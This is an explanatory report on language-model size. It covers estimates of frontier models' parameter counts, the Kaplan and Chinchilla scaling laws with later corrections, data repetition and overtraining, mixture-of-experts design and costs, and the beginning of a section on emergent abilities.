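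The two Grok models are the best test, because Elon Musk, who gave their sizes, runs the company that made them, and Li did not use them to fit the line. Both estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of Musk's figures. The estimates also support the idea that xAI moved its users from a model of about 3 trillion parameters to a much smaller one.

The estimates for OpenAI's models agree less well. Every figure lies within Li's interval, but Erdil's method puts GPT-4 at about eight times the size of GPT-4o, while factual recall puts it at only 1.6 times. GPT-4o may recall unusually many facts for its size, or the leaked figure for GPT-4 may be too high. The evidence that leading models shrank after GPT-4 is therefore solid for open models but weaker for closed ones.

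### Chip memory and the 10-trillion figure for Mythos

A model is cheapest to run when it fits in the memory of one group of tightly linked chips. An Nvidia server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, and a rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips has about 21 terabytes. Forum analysts usually reserve half for the parameters and half for the conversations in progress. At one byte per parameter, a GB300 rack has room for about 10 trillion parameters.

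The forum writer Vladimir Nesov judged that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were "probably at multiple trillions" of total parameters, because Google had systems with 8 terabytes of linked memory and Amazon had systems with 6. Li's estimate for Opus 4.5 is lower, at 0.9 trillion, though its interval extends to 2.9 trillion.

The forum estimate for Mythos 5 also draws on training compute. It assumes that in late 2025 Anthropic could devote about 300 megawatts of chips to one training run. Running them for three months at 40 percent efficiency would give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the best ratio for such a model is 120 training tokens per active parameter, the 6ND rule becomes 720 × N², and N is about 1.3 trillion active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, the total is about 10 trillion, which also fits the rack.

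None of those inputs comes from Anthropic, and the result is sensitive to them. In Kimi K3, one parameter in 27 is active. For a model with one in 30 active, the recommended ratio in the same analysis is 240 tokens per active parameter, which leads to a total of more than 28 trillion parameters, too many to fit in the rack at one byte each. The memory limit only caps the size of model Anthropic could serve efficiently, and the company may have chosen a smaller one. Analysts using this kind of reasoning have produced separate estimates for GPT-5 of 300 to 900 billion parameters and 2 trillion, depending partly on whether they thought OpenAI had designed it for older or newer Nvidia servers.

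The press has also reported 10 trillion parameters for Mythos, on weaker evidence. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traces the number to a Geeky Gadgets article and notes that no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic supports it. By August 2026, Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* described a planned Chinese model of up to 10 trillion parameters as close to Mythos in size, as if the size of Mythos were known. The forum estimate may not be independent confirmation, because the number was already circulating.

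Li's estimate for Claude Fable 5, based on factual recall, is a partial check on the size of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two 5.1 models are the same except for their safeguards. If that was also true of version 5, Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters applies to Mythos 5 too, and 10 trillion is near the top of the estimate's interval. Several trillion is a reasonable guess, and 10 trillion is possible but unconfirmed.

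There is even less evidence about the size of the newest models. Li's table includes neither GPT-6 nor Gemini 4, and it leaves out the Gemini 3 family because using Gemini 3.1 Pro as a landmark inflated its score. An unsourced figure of 10 trillion parameters for GPT-6 circulated on forums before the model's release.

### How Erdil's forecasts have held up

Erdil gave 80 percent odds that most next-generation models, by which he meant GPT-5 and Claude 4 or a Claude 3.5 Opus, would be larger than GPT-4. Grok 3 is larger if Musk's figure is right, and GPT-4.5 probably is if its price reflected its size. Li estimates that GPT-5 has 2.0 trillion parameters, just above the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but the interval starts at 0.6 trillion, so GPT-5 could be smaller. The forecast failed for open-weight models, none of which exceeded 1.8 trillion parameters until Kimi K3 in July 2026.

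Erdil's other forecast, of less than tenfold growth in three years, runs until about 2028. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would be 30 trillion, and the largest model Musk has said is in training has 10 trillion. Erdil expected customers' budgets to limit model size. He calculated that a model of about 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 hardware, and guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion would beat it by reasoning for longer. By contrast, the forum analysis behind the Mythos estimate projects a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 that would cost about $46 per million output tokens to run on that year's chips.

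## Training experiments that vary size, data and compute

Researchers train many similar models, varying the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of compute, to find out whether scale itself lowers the loss. The main experiments used dense models; mixture-of-experts models follow their own scaling laws.

### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They also varied the models' shape, which made little difference. A 6-layer model with a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600.

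The loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs were plentiful. In a power law, every doubling of the input lowers the loss by the same percentage. For parameters, the fitted law was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

and the laws for tokens and compute had the same form with different constants.

| Input | Exponent | Effect of doubling the input | Increase needed to halve the loss |
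|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% lower loss | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% lower loss | 1,500 times |
| Training compute, optimally spent | 0.050 | 3.4% lower loss | 1 million times |

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that these exponents are small, so the returns diminish quickly. But the trends were very regular, holding over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute with no sign of leveling off.

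The group also worked out how to divide a compute budget. Larger models learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping early, when its loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice, training Gopher and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each and the 530-billion-parameter model MT-NLG on only 270 billion.

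### Chinchilla and equal growth

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

One method used training curves. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another method fixed the compute in advance. For each of nine budgets, they trained small models on many tokens and large models on few, and plotted the final losses. The losses formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. For the last method, they fitted a formula to all the results:

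L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Under the 6ND rule, a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to train a larger model on fewer tokens. The model size that minimizes the loss grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for a, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With a near 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should use about three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

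The group tested this at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, the size given by Kaplan's law. They also repeated the fixed-budget experiment on other data, and got values for a of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

### The formula applied to Gopher and Chinchilla

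Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The published formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.088. The two models used similar compute by the 6ND rule (six times parameters times training tokens), with 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

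The formula also shows that adding parameters lowers the loss only slightly when the data stay fixed. A model with ten times Gopher's parameters, or 2.8 trillion, trained on the same 300 billion tokens would need ten times the compute and have a loss of 1.965, which is 0.028 lower than Gopher's but still higher than Chinchilla's. Using that compute to train a Gopher-sized model on ten times the tokens instead would lower the loss by 0.119, to 1.874. By the formula, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large, because the shortage of data alone would keep its loss above 1.94.

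Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla's developers also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different vocabulary of tokens. Large runs are so expensive that these two models were their only test at that scale.

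### An error in the published formula

The formula's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of points in a chart in the Chinchilla paper. They fitted the same formula to these results and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

They had noticed that the published formula implied a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that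 the program stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse.

| Model | Loss, published formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Gopher with ten times the parameters | 1.965 | 1.972 |
| Gopher with ten times the tokens | 1.874 | 1.924 |

The correction strengthens the main finding because the formula now agrees with the other two methods, with a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter. But it halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher. The original formula also implied that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla. Under the corrected formula, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could, using nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute.

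*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's key results also withstand sizable perturbations.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann's group blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's setup and changed one thing after another. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. Results on the other were similar.

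| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's group left the final layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of its compute estimates. This understated the compute of the larger models by about 10 percent and that of the smallest by about 90 percent. The group's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. The long warm-up made small models look worse than they were, and both choices distorted the trend. The learning-rate schedule,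 which Hoffmann had offered as the explanation, made little difference.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan's group leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. This hardly matters for a large model, but those parameters can make up half of a model with 20 million. When the researchers took Chinchilla's formula, counted parameters Kaplan's way and looked only at models of Kaplan's sizes, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studied a different type of network, likewise got 0.75 with Kaplan's count.

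The two explanations overlap, and both support increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Kaplan's group extrapolated to very large models from results skewed by a bias that affects only small ones.

The loss exponents for parameters also look very different, at 0.076 in Kaplan's law and about 0.35 in Hoffmann's. Kaplan's formula has no E, so it predicts that the loss eventually approaches zero. Hoffmann's exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more parameters can remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out E makes the exponents come out far too low and the fit much worse.

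### Overtraining to save on running costs

Hoffmann's rule ignores running costs, which are why developers began to overtrain their models. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added those costs to the calculation. They fixed the loss they wanted and looked for the model that would reach it with the least total compute:

6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

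Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text would save 17 percent of the total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent. But the developer has to guess the demand before training starts.

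Overtraining raises loss surprisingly little. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The corrected formula gives such a model a loss of 1.930. The lowest loss possible with the same training compute would be 1.920, from a model with about 250 billion parameters, but that model would cost three and a half times as much to run. These figures are only illustrative, because Meta's training text differed from the text used to fit the formula.

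Sardana and colleagues also checked whether small models eventually stop learning. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model went above 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout, but formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra text would help. The loss that the formula predicts for the overtrained Llama model is therefore probably slightly too low.

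### Repeating the training text

Both groups' advice assumes that developers can always get more text. Developers who can't may train on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to measure how much repeating text helps. Two of the models had 8.7 billion parameters each and trained on the same total number of tokens. The one that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the one that went through 178 billion tokens once.

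They fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. The fitted value of R* is about 15. Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 epochs about 10.5 times. Repeats can never make the text worth more than 16 times its original amount.

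Extra parameters lost their value even faster than extra epochs, so with limited text it is better to spend additional compute mostly on more epochs. In one test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss with the same compute. Adding computer code to the training text roughly doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language.

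Developers can also supplement their data with text derived from the original. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the scaling laws to this case and distinguishes between situations where the main limit is compute, fresh data or model size. Its models have at most 600 million parameters, so it does not test this at anywhere near the scale of current models.

### Why loss might follow a power law

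Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their power laws and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Such a theory would also help in judging how far the laws extend.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, learned in order of how often they are useful. A small model learns only common skills, such as basic grammar. A larger one has room for rarer skills, but each of these helps with fewer tokens, so the loss falls more and more slowly as models grow. If how often skills are useful follows a power law, so does the loss. The theory also predicts that individual abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. The researchers sorted the behavior of real language models into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies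 roughly fit the measured exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive the effect of model size on loss from how a model stores concepts. A model with a width of a few thousand numbers has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens and many more abstract concepts, so it lets the representations overlap. This is called superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. For geometric reasons, when many representations share a space, their typical squared overlap is proportional to 1/width. The theory therefore predicts that doubling the width halves the part of the loss that depends on model size, almost regardless of how common each concept is.

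In four families of open-weight models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that this part of the loss fell as width^−0.91, close to the predicted exponent of −1. The Chinchilla results imply an exponent of −0.88. Parameter count grows roughly as width^2.5, so halving this part of the loss takes nearly six times as many parameters.

Training on text with a different mix of skills should change the exponent if Michaud's group is right, but should usually make no difference if Liu's group is right. The superposition theory from Liu's group has better numerical support so far, but it rests on a toy model without the layers that process text, and the group did not solve even that model exactly.

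Other researchers derive the exponents from properties of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) predicts an exponent for parameters of about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. Kaplan's exponent would imply 53 dimensions and the corrected Chinchilla exponent about 11.5, so any test of this theory depends heavily on whether the fit includes E. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. The predictions closely matched the results of models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, with nothing adjusted to fit.

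### Whether the laws hold at today's sizes

None of these experiments included a model with a trillion parameters. Most of the controlled runs trained models with fewer than 16 billion. The largest model that Hoffmann's group compared with Chinchilla, MT-NLG, has 530 billion. Kimi K3 has more than five times as many total parameters as MT-NLG, although its 104 billion active parameters are within the range of sizes that the experiments covered.

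Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to fail at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the loss they predicted from compute was lower than the loss they predicted from the amount of training text. Kimi K2's training compute was more than three times the 9 × 10²³ FLOP estimate. Hoffmann's formula avoids the contradiction because the data grow along with the model and the loss levels off toward E.

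Hoffmann's methods give very different estimates of how much data a dense model with a trillion parameters should be trained on. The estimate is 21 trillion tokens from the training curves, 94 trillion from the published formula and about 16 trillion from the corrected formula. Hoffmann's group also found that the best model size grows slightly more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, which suggests that the best models at very large compute budgets may be smaller than any of these estimates imply.

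Liu and colleagues expect a change somewhere above 70 billion parameters for a different reason. Up to that size, developers made models wider as they grew, but between 70 and 700 billion parameters they mostly added layers. Extra layers don't reduce the overlap between concepts, so the loss may follow a different curve. Liu and colleagues also suggest that widening models further is possible but inefficient.

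Recent tests of short extrapolations are encouraging. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model trained with ten times the compute of the largest run used to fit its formula, and the measured loss was 2.76. Longer extrapolations depend more on the choice of formula and data. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's errors were about a third of Chinchilla's for models larger than those in the fit, but nearly the same as Chinchilla's for the most distant predictions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that a formula fitted to models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can fail at other ratios. In its tests, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 percent of the variation at new ratios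 and the Kaplan formula 50 percent. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check them.

It is therefore reasonable to expect that, at today's sizes, a larger model trained on more data will still reach a lower loss. How much lower is uncertain, and a small error in an exponent greatly changes the predicted loss when compute grows a hundredfold.

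### What loss curves leave out

The loss averages over every token, including many that are trivial to predict, so its size is hard to interpret. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 0.026 lower than Gopher's, so it typically gave the right token a probability about 3 percent higher. Chinchilla also scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a gain that nobody could have worked out from the difference in loss.

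Models with lower loss tend to score higher on tests. Sardana and colleagues found a tight correlation between loss and average results on a large set of tests, and at lower losses, a given improvement in loss brought a larger gain in scores. But an average can hide weaker results in particular subjects. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might conceal abrupt changes in what models can do. Tests of ability are needed to find out whether it does.

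Losses are also comparable only between models that use the same text and the same tokens. A model trained on simple stories will have a lower loss than one trained on research papers, without being more capable. The curves describe only pretraining. Liu and colleagues note that models with the same loss may differ in how well they reason or how much they gain from reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the work on leading models.

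## Sparse models and how trillions of parameters became affordable

Nearly every openly documented model above a trillion parameters is a mixture of experts, because extra experts add very little arithmetic per token.

### How a token passes through the experts

Each layer of an ordinary language model has two main parts. Attention relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. Moonshot's download page for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, all but one of which have 896 experts.

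In each of those 92 layers, a token goes through four steps:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component called the router multiplies this list by a separate row of parameters for each expert, which gives 896 scores between 0 and 1.
2. The router selects the 16 experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer compresses the token to 3,584 numbers and passes them to the 16 experts. Each expert processes them with its own parameters.
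4. The layer adds up the 16 outputs, weighting each by its expert's score divided by the sum of the 16 scores, and expands the result to 7,168 numbers. It also adds the output of two shared experts, which run on every token.

The next token may go to a different set of 16 experts, and the same token gets a new selection in the next layer. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

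Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million in total. Multiplying by the number of experts and layers shows where K3's parameters are:

| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 2,723 billion | 49 billion |
| Everything else | 55 billion | 55 billion |
| Total | 2,778 billion | 104 billion |

The selectable experts hold 98 percent of the parameters but account for less than half of the computation on each token. The rest of the computation comes from attention, the shared experts and the other parts that always run.

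### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and are sent still more tokens, while others get almost no training. The chips that hold the overused experts also take longer to finish, and the other chips sit idle until they do.

DeepSeek-V3's developers dealt with this by adding a correction to each expert's score. The correction affects which experts the router selects but not how much weight their outputs get. After every training step, the program raises the correction slightly for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. According to Neurohive, the difficulty is that small adjustments even out the load slowly, while large ones make it swing back and forth.

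Moonshot's method for K3, called Quantile Balancing, calculates the correction directly. If the load is even, each expert receives 16/896 of the tokens, or one in 56. For every token, the program finds the score an expert needs to be among the top 16. It then sets each expert's correction so that the expert clears this threshold on one token in 56. Changing the corrections also moves the thresholds, so the program repeats the calculation at each step. The load evens out within a few steps. Tim Rots's *Kimi K3*, an independent reimplementation of the model, keeps the corrections fixed after training.

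### Why a sparse model still needs many chips

The next token might require any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory. Moonshot compressed only K3's selectable experts to 4 bits per parameter. If the other 55 billion parameters take two bytes each, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, plus the scaling factors that the 4-bit format stores for each group of 32 parameters. Storing every parameter at 4 bits would take 1.4 terabytes.

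The amount of computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, not the total. K3 needs about 208 billion operations to process a token, two for each active parameter. A dense model of the same total size would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. The same ratio applies in training, which is why developers can afford models of this size.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested the model on Nvidia hardware for an August 2026 article, *Kimi K3*. The model was too large for one server with B200 chips, but it fit on one with the newer B300 chips, leaving room for about 3.25 million tokens of conversation. The test used recorded coding sessions with a median input of 142,000 tokens, so about 23 typical sessions could fit in that space, but total output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions.

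A sparse model uses chips inefficiently when it serves few users at once. Each expert handles only one token in 56, and a model usually generates one token at a time for each conversation, so giving every expert 100 tokens to process together would take about 5,600 conversations. With fewer, the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory and do very little arithmetic with them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found a similar problem in training. Estimates that treat the experts' many small calculations as one large one can overstate the chips' efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

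Moonshot recommends running *Kimi K3* on at least 64 linked chips. With the experts spread evenly over 64 chips, each chip holds 14 per layer. That leaves far more memory for conversations, and the system can collect tokens from many users for each expert.

The chips then exchange a lot of data, because each token must travel to its experts and back in all 92 layers. The traffic is proportional to the number of active experts times the length of the list sent to each. Kimi K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts, and K3 sends 3,584 to each of 16, so the traffic per layer is the same. SemiAnalysis suggests Moonshot may have chosen K3's dimensions to keep it the same. The compression comes from *LatentMoE* (2026), which reports that using the savings to add experts improved performance for a given running cost in models of up to 95 billion parameters.

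### What inactive parameters are worth

To find out whether parameters help when they add no arithmetic, researchers compare models with the same compute and different numbers of experts.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, Google, 2021) replaced feed-forward networks in T5, an earlier dense model, with sets of experts and ran one expert per token, which kept the arithmetic per token about the same. On the same hardware, a version with 64 experts took about a seventh of the training time to match the smaller dense baseline. But more parameters did not always give better results on tests. The paper's 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading test, while a 395-billion-parameter model that did several times as much arithmetic per token scored 89.6.

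Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained models with up to 512 experts. Adding experts lowered the loss, but less so for larger models. Extrapolating from their best routing method, they predicted the benefit would disappear once the underlying dense model reached roughly 900 billion parameters.

That prediction depended on their setup, in which every model trained on the same 130 billion tokens and every expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the amount of training and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grew with scale.

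In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of training compute. As the pretraining budget grew, the best models had more total parameters but used fewer of them on each token. But when they fixed the total number of parameters, as a memory limit would, a larger budget favored using a larger share of them on each token.

*Kimi K2* provides the clearest data on how the number of experts affects the compute needed for training. Moonshot kept 8 selectable experts active and varied the total from 64 to 512. The table shows how much compute each design needed to reach a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 1.5, relative to the 384-expert design that Moonshot chose.

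| Total experts | Experts per active expert | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 times |
| 128 | 16 | 1.39 times |
| 256 | 32 | 1.15 times |
| 384 | 48 | 1 |

Each of the first two doublings cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2. Going from 64 to 384 experts multiplies the expert parameters, and the memory needed to hold them, by six but cuts compute by only 41 percent. Moonshot stopped at 384 because more experts would have made the system harder to run. The experiments were small, using about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP of training compute each. The full Kimi K2 used thousands of times as much, so Moonshot was relying on the trend to continue at larger scale.

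Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon tested how sparse a model should be. They trained models with up to 79 billion total parameters and found that, at equal compute, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the highest level in their data, where about 98 percent of the parameters were inactive.

But developers pay for chips and time rather than for theoretical operations. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts into smaller pieces also lowered the loss, up to a point, but the finest division took 2.66 times as long. With a budget of four eight-GPU servers for five days, the best design was therefore less sparse than the one chosen by counting operations alone, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs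 reverses when the budget is hardware time instead of operations.

In all of these experiments, inactive parameters improved the model, but each one helped much less than an active parameter. The theoretical gain also shrinks once the overhead of moving data between chips is counted.

### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency

Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that the model has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. According to Neurohive, this means K3's design needs about 40% as much training compute as K2's to reach the same validation loss. Because the figure is based on loss, it does not imply that K3 is 2.5 times as capable.

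Greater sparsity probably explains little of the gain. K3 has 56 selectable experts for each active one, compared with 48 in K2. If the trend in Moonshot's earlier experiments still holds, that change would save only about 5 percent of the compute. Measured by parameters, K3 is slightly less sparse than K2, since it uses 3.7 percent of its parameters on each token, compared with 3.1 percent for K2.

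Moonshot also changed much else:

- **Attention over long texts.** In about three-quarters of the layers, K3 keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The cost of these layers therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, not to its square.
- **Connections between layers.** Each layer can draw selectively on the results of earlier groups of layers. SemiAnalysis puts the gain from this change alone at 1.25 times.
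- **Training settings and data.** Moonshot readjusted the batch size, the learning rate, the model's shape and the ratio of tokens to parameters, and it improved the training data.

If the gains multiply, the better connections and the extra sparsity account for a factor of about 1.3. That leaves a factor of about 1.9 for the new attention layers, compressed experts, training settings and data combined.

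K3 also does more than three times as much arithmetic per token as K2, so its better results come from more computation as well as greater efficiency.

### Why M6-10T was not ahead of its time

Alibaba's researchers trained M6-10T, a model with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 GPUs by keeping part of the model in the computers' ordinary memory. They also started training with all the layers sharing one set of parameters. They later gave each layer its own copy and let the copies diverge, so the model had far fewer than 10 trillion separate parameters for the first part of training.

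The hardware limits how much training the model can have received. If all 512 GPUs were A100s, Nvidia's fastest AI chips at the time, running at their full speed of 312 trillion operations per second for ten days, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of GPT-3's training compute and less than a twentieth of Kimi K2's. Real training runs achieve well below full speed, so the actual total would have been lower.

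Each selectable expert also trains on only part of the text. In Kimi K2, each one processed about one token in 48, or roughly 320 billion of the 15.5 trillion, slightly more than GPT-3's entire training run. To match K2's ratio of 15 training tokens per stored parameter, Alibaba would have had to train M6-10T on 150 trillion tokens. It used far fewer, so training could not improve most of the extra parameters much.

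### Reading a headline total

The memory a sparse model needs depends on both its total parameter count and the number of bits each parameter takes. The total parameter count is also a rough guide to how many facts the model can recall.

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it needs to produce an answer. MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3 have almost the same total, but K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and M4 uses 66 billion, so K3 does nearly 60 percent more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 both use 49 billion per token, although DeepSeek's model has 1.6 times as many parameters in total.

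Neither a sparse model's active parameter count nor its total can be compared directly with a dense model's parameter count. Given the same training text, a well-trained sparse model should do better than a dense model the size of its active parameters, because its other experts also contribute. It should do worse than a dense model the size of its total, which would use every parameter on every token. K3 should therefore perform like a dense model with between 104 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters.

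## Whether larger models gain new abilities

A lower loss matters to users only if the model can then do things it couldn't do before. Researchers usually look for new abilities by giving the same test to a series of models that one developer trained in the same way at different scales.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near the level of guessing over a wide range of scales and then climbed sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' curve. The table, which covers only dense models, shows where some of these abilities appeared.

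| Ability | Models | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

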